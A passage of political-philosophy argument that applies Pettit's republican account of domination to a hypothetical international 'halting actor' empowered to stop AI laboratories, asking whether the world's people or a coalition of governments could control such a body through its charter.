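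In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) reject this argument because they think a group can dominate someone only if its members know of their shared purpose. Pettit gives the example of a café full of hostile racists. They dominate a customer if each knows that the others would back him in telling the customer to leave. If they were all hostile but none knew that the others were, the customer would be at risk of domination but not yet under anyone's power.

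Pettit's 2026 paper also distinguishes a town council from the lifeguards it employs. The council can make a new plan whenever a new danger appears, while the lifeguards have ready plans for a few kinds of emergency. He thinks a people acting under a constitution is like the lifeguards and has no ready plan for persecuting a particular citizen. The content of the plans still matters, and he accepts that lifeguards with unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim would dominate swimmers. A procedure that let the world's people stop any laboratory they named would give them that sort of power, which is a reason to limit them to general rules like those in the charter.

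Simpson's point about staying on good terms helps show where this reply works. A slave with three masters has good reason to flatter them, but a researcher has no reason to flatter eight billion strangers, because most of them will never hear of her and could not agree on a plan against her if they did.

She might have reason to flatter their governments. Governments resemble the town council much more than the lifeguards, because they have permanent staff who talk to one another and can make new plans at any time. If governments controlled the actor, a few dozen of them might agree to rewrite the tests to stop a laboratory that had embarrassed them all. Pettit's reply applies to a public that can act only through fixed procedures, not to a coalition of governments. Protecting people from such a coalition would require general rules, independent courts and citizens willing to punish their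 own government for joining in.

At present, the world's people have no procedures for acting together. They elect no world parliament. Most UN General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, and treaties generally bind only the states that join them. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Pettit's reply to Simpson therefore succeeds here, since people without a common plan cannot dominate anyone together, but for the same reason they cannot control the halting actor.

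Pettit's own argument about despots supports this conclusion. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie thought that subjects keep a despot in power by obeying him and paying his taxes, so they could bring him down by stopping. Pettit replies that subjects who know how to obey together still lack a plan for stopping together. People living under the halting actor would be in the same position if they kept its data centres running and paid its fees but had no agreed way to change its charter.

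They might find one, as Americans did in 1787 when they proposed a new constitution by a route that their existing one did not allow. Pettit describes this as a power that a people might come to have, so he does not think a people already dominates anyone with it. By the same reasoning, people do not yet control anyone with it. The halting actor could not claim to be under popular control just because people might one day create the procedures they lacked.

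On Pettit's account, the controlled actor does not dominate people if everyone affected has an equal and effective share in making and changing its charter. No existing institution could give them that share. A council of governments could come closest if its members voted as equals, had to follow general rules and could revoke the actor's authority after a delay. People who can remove their own government would then have a small, indirect share of control, but people living under autocrats would have none, and their rulers would help write the charter. Any protection for people under autocrats would have to come from limits such as Article 3.
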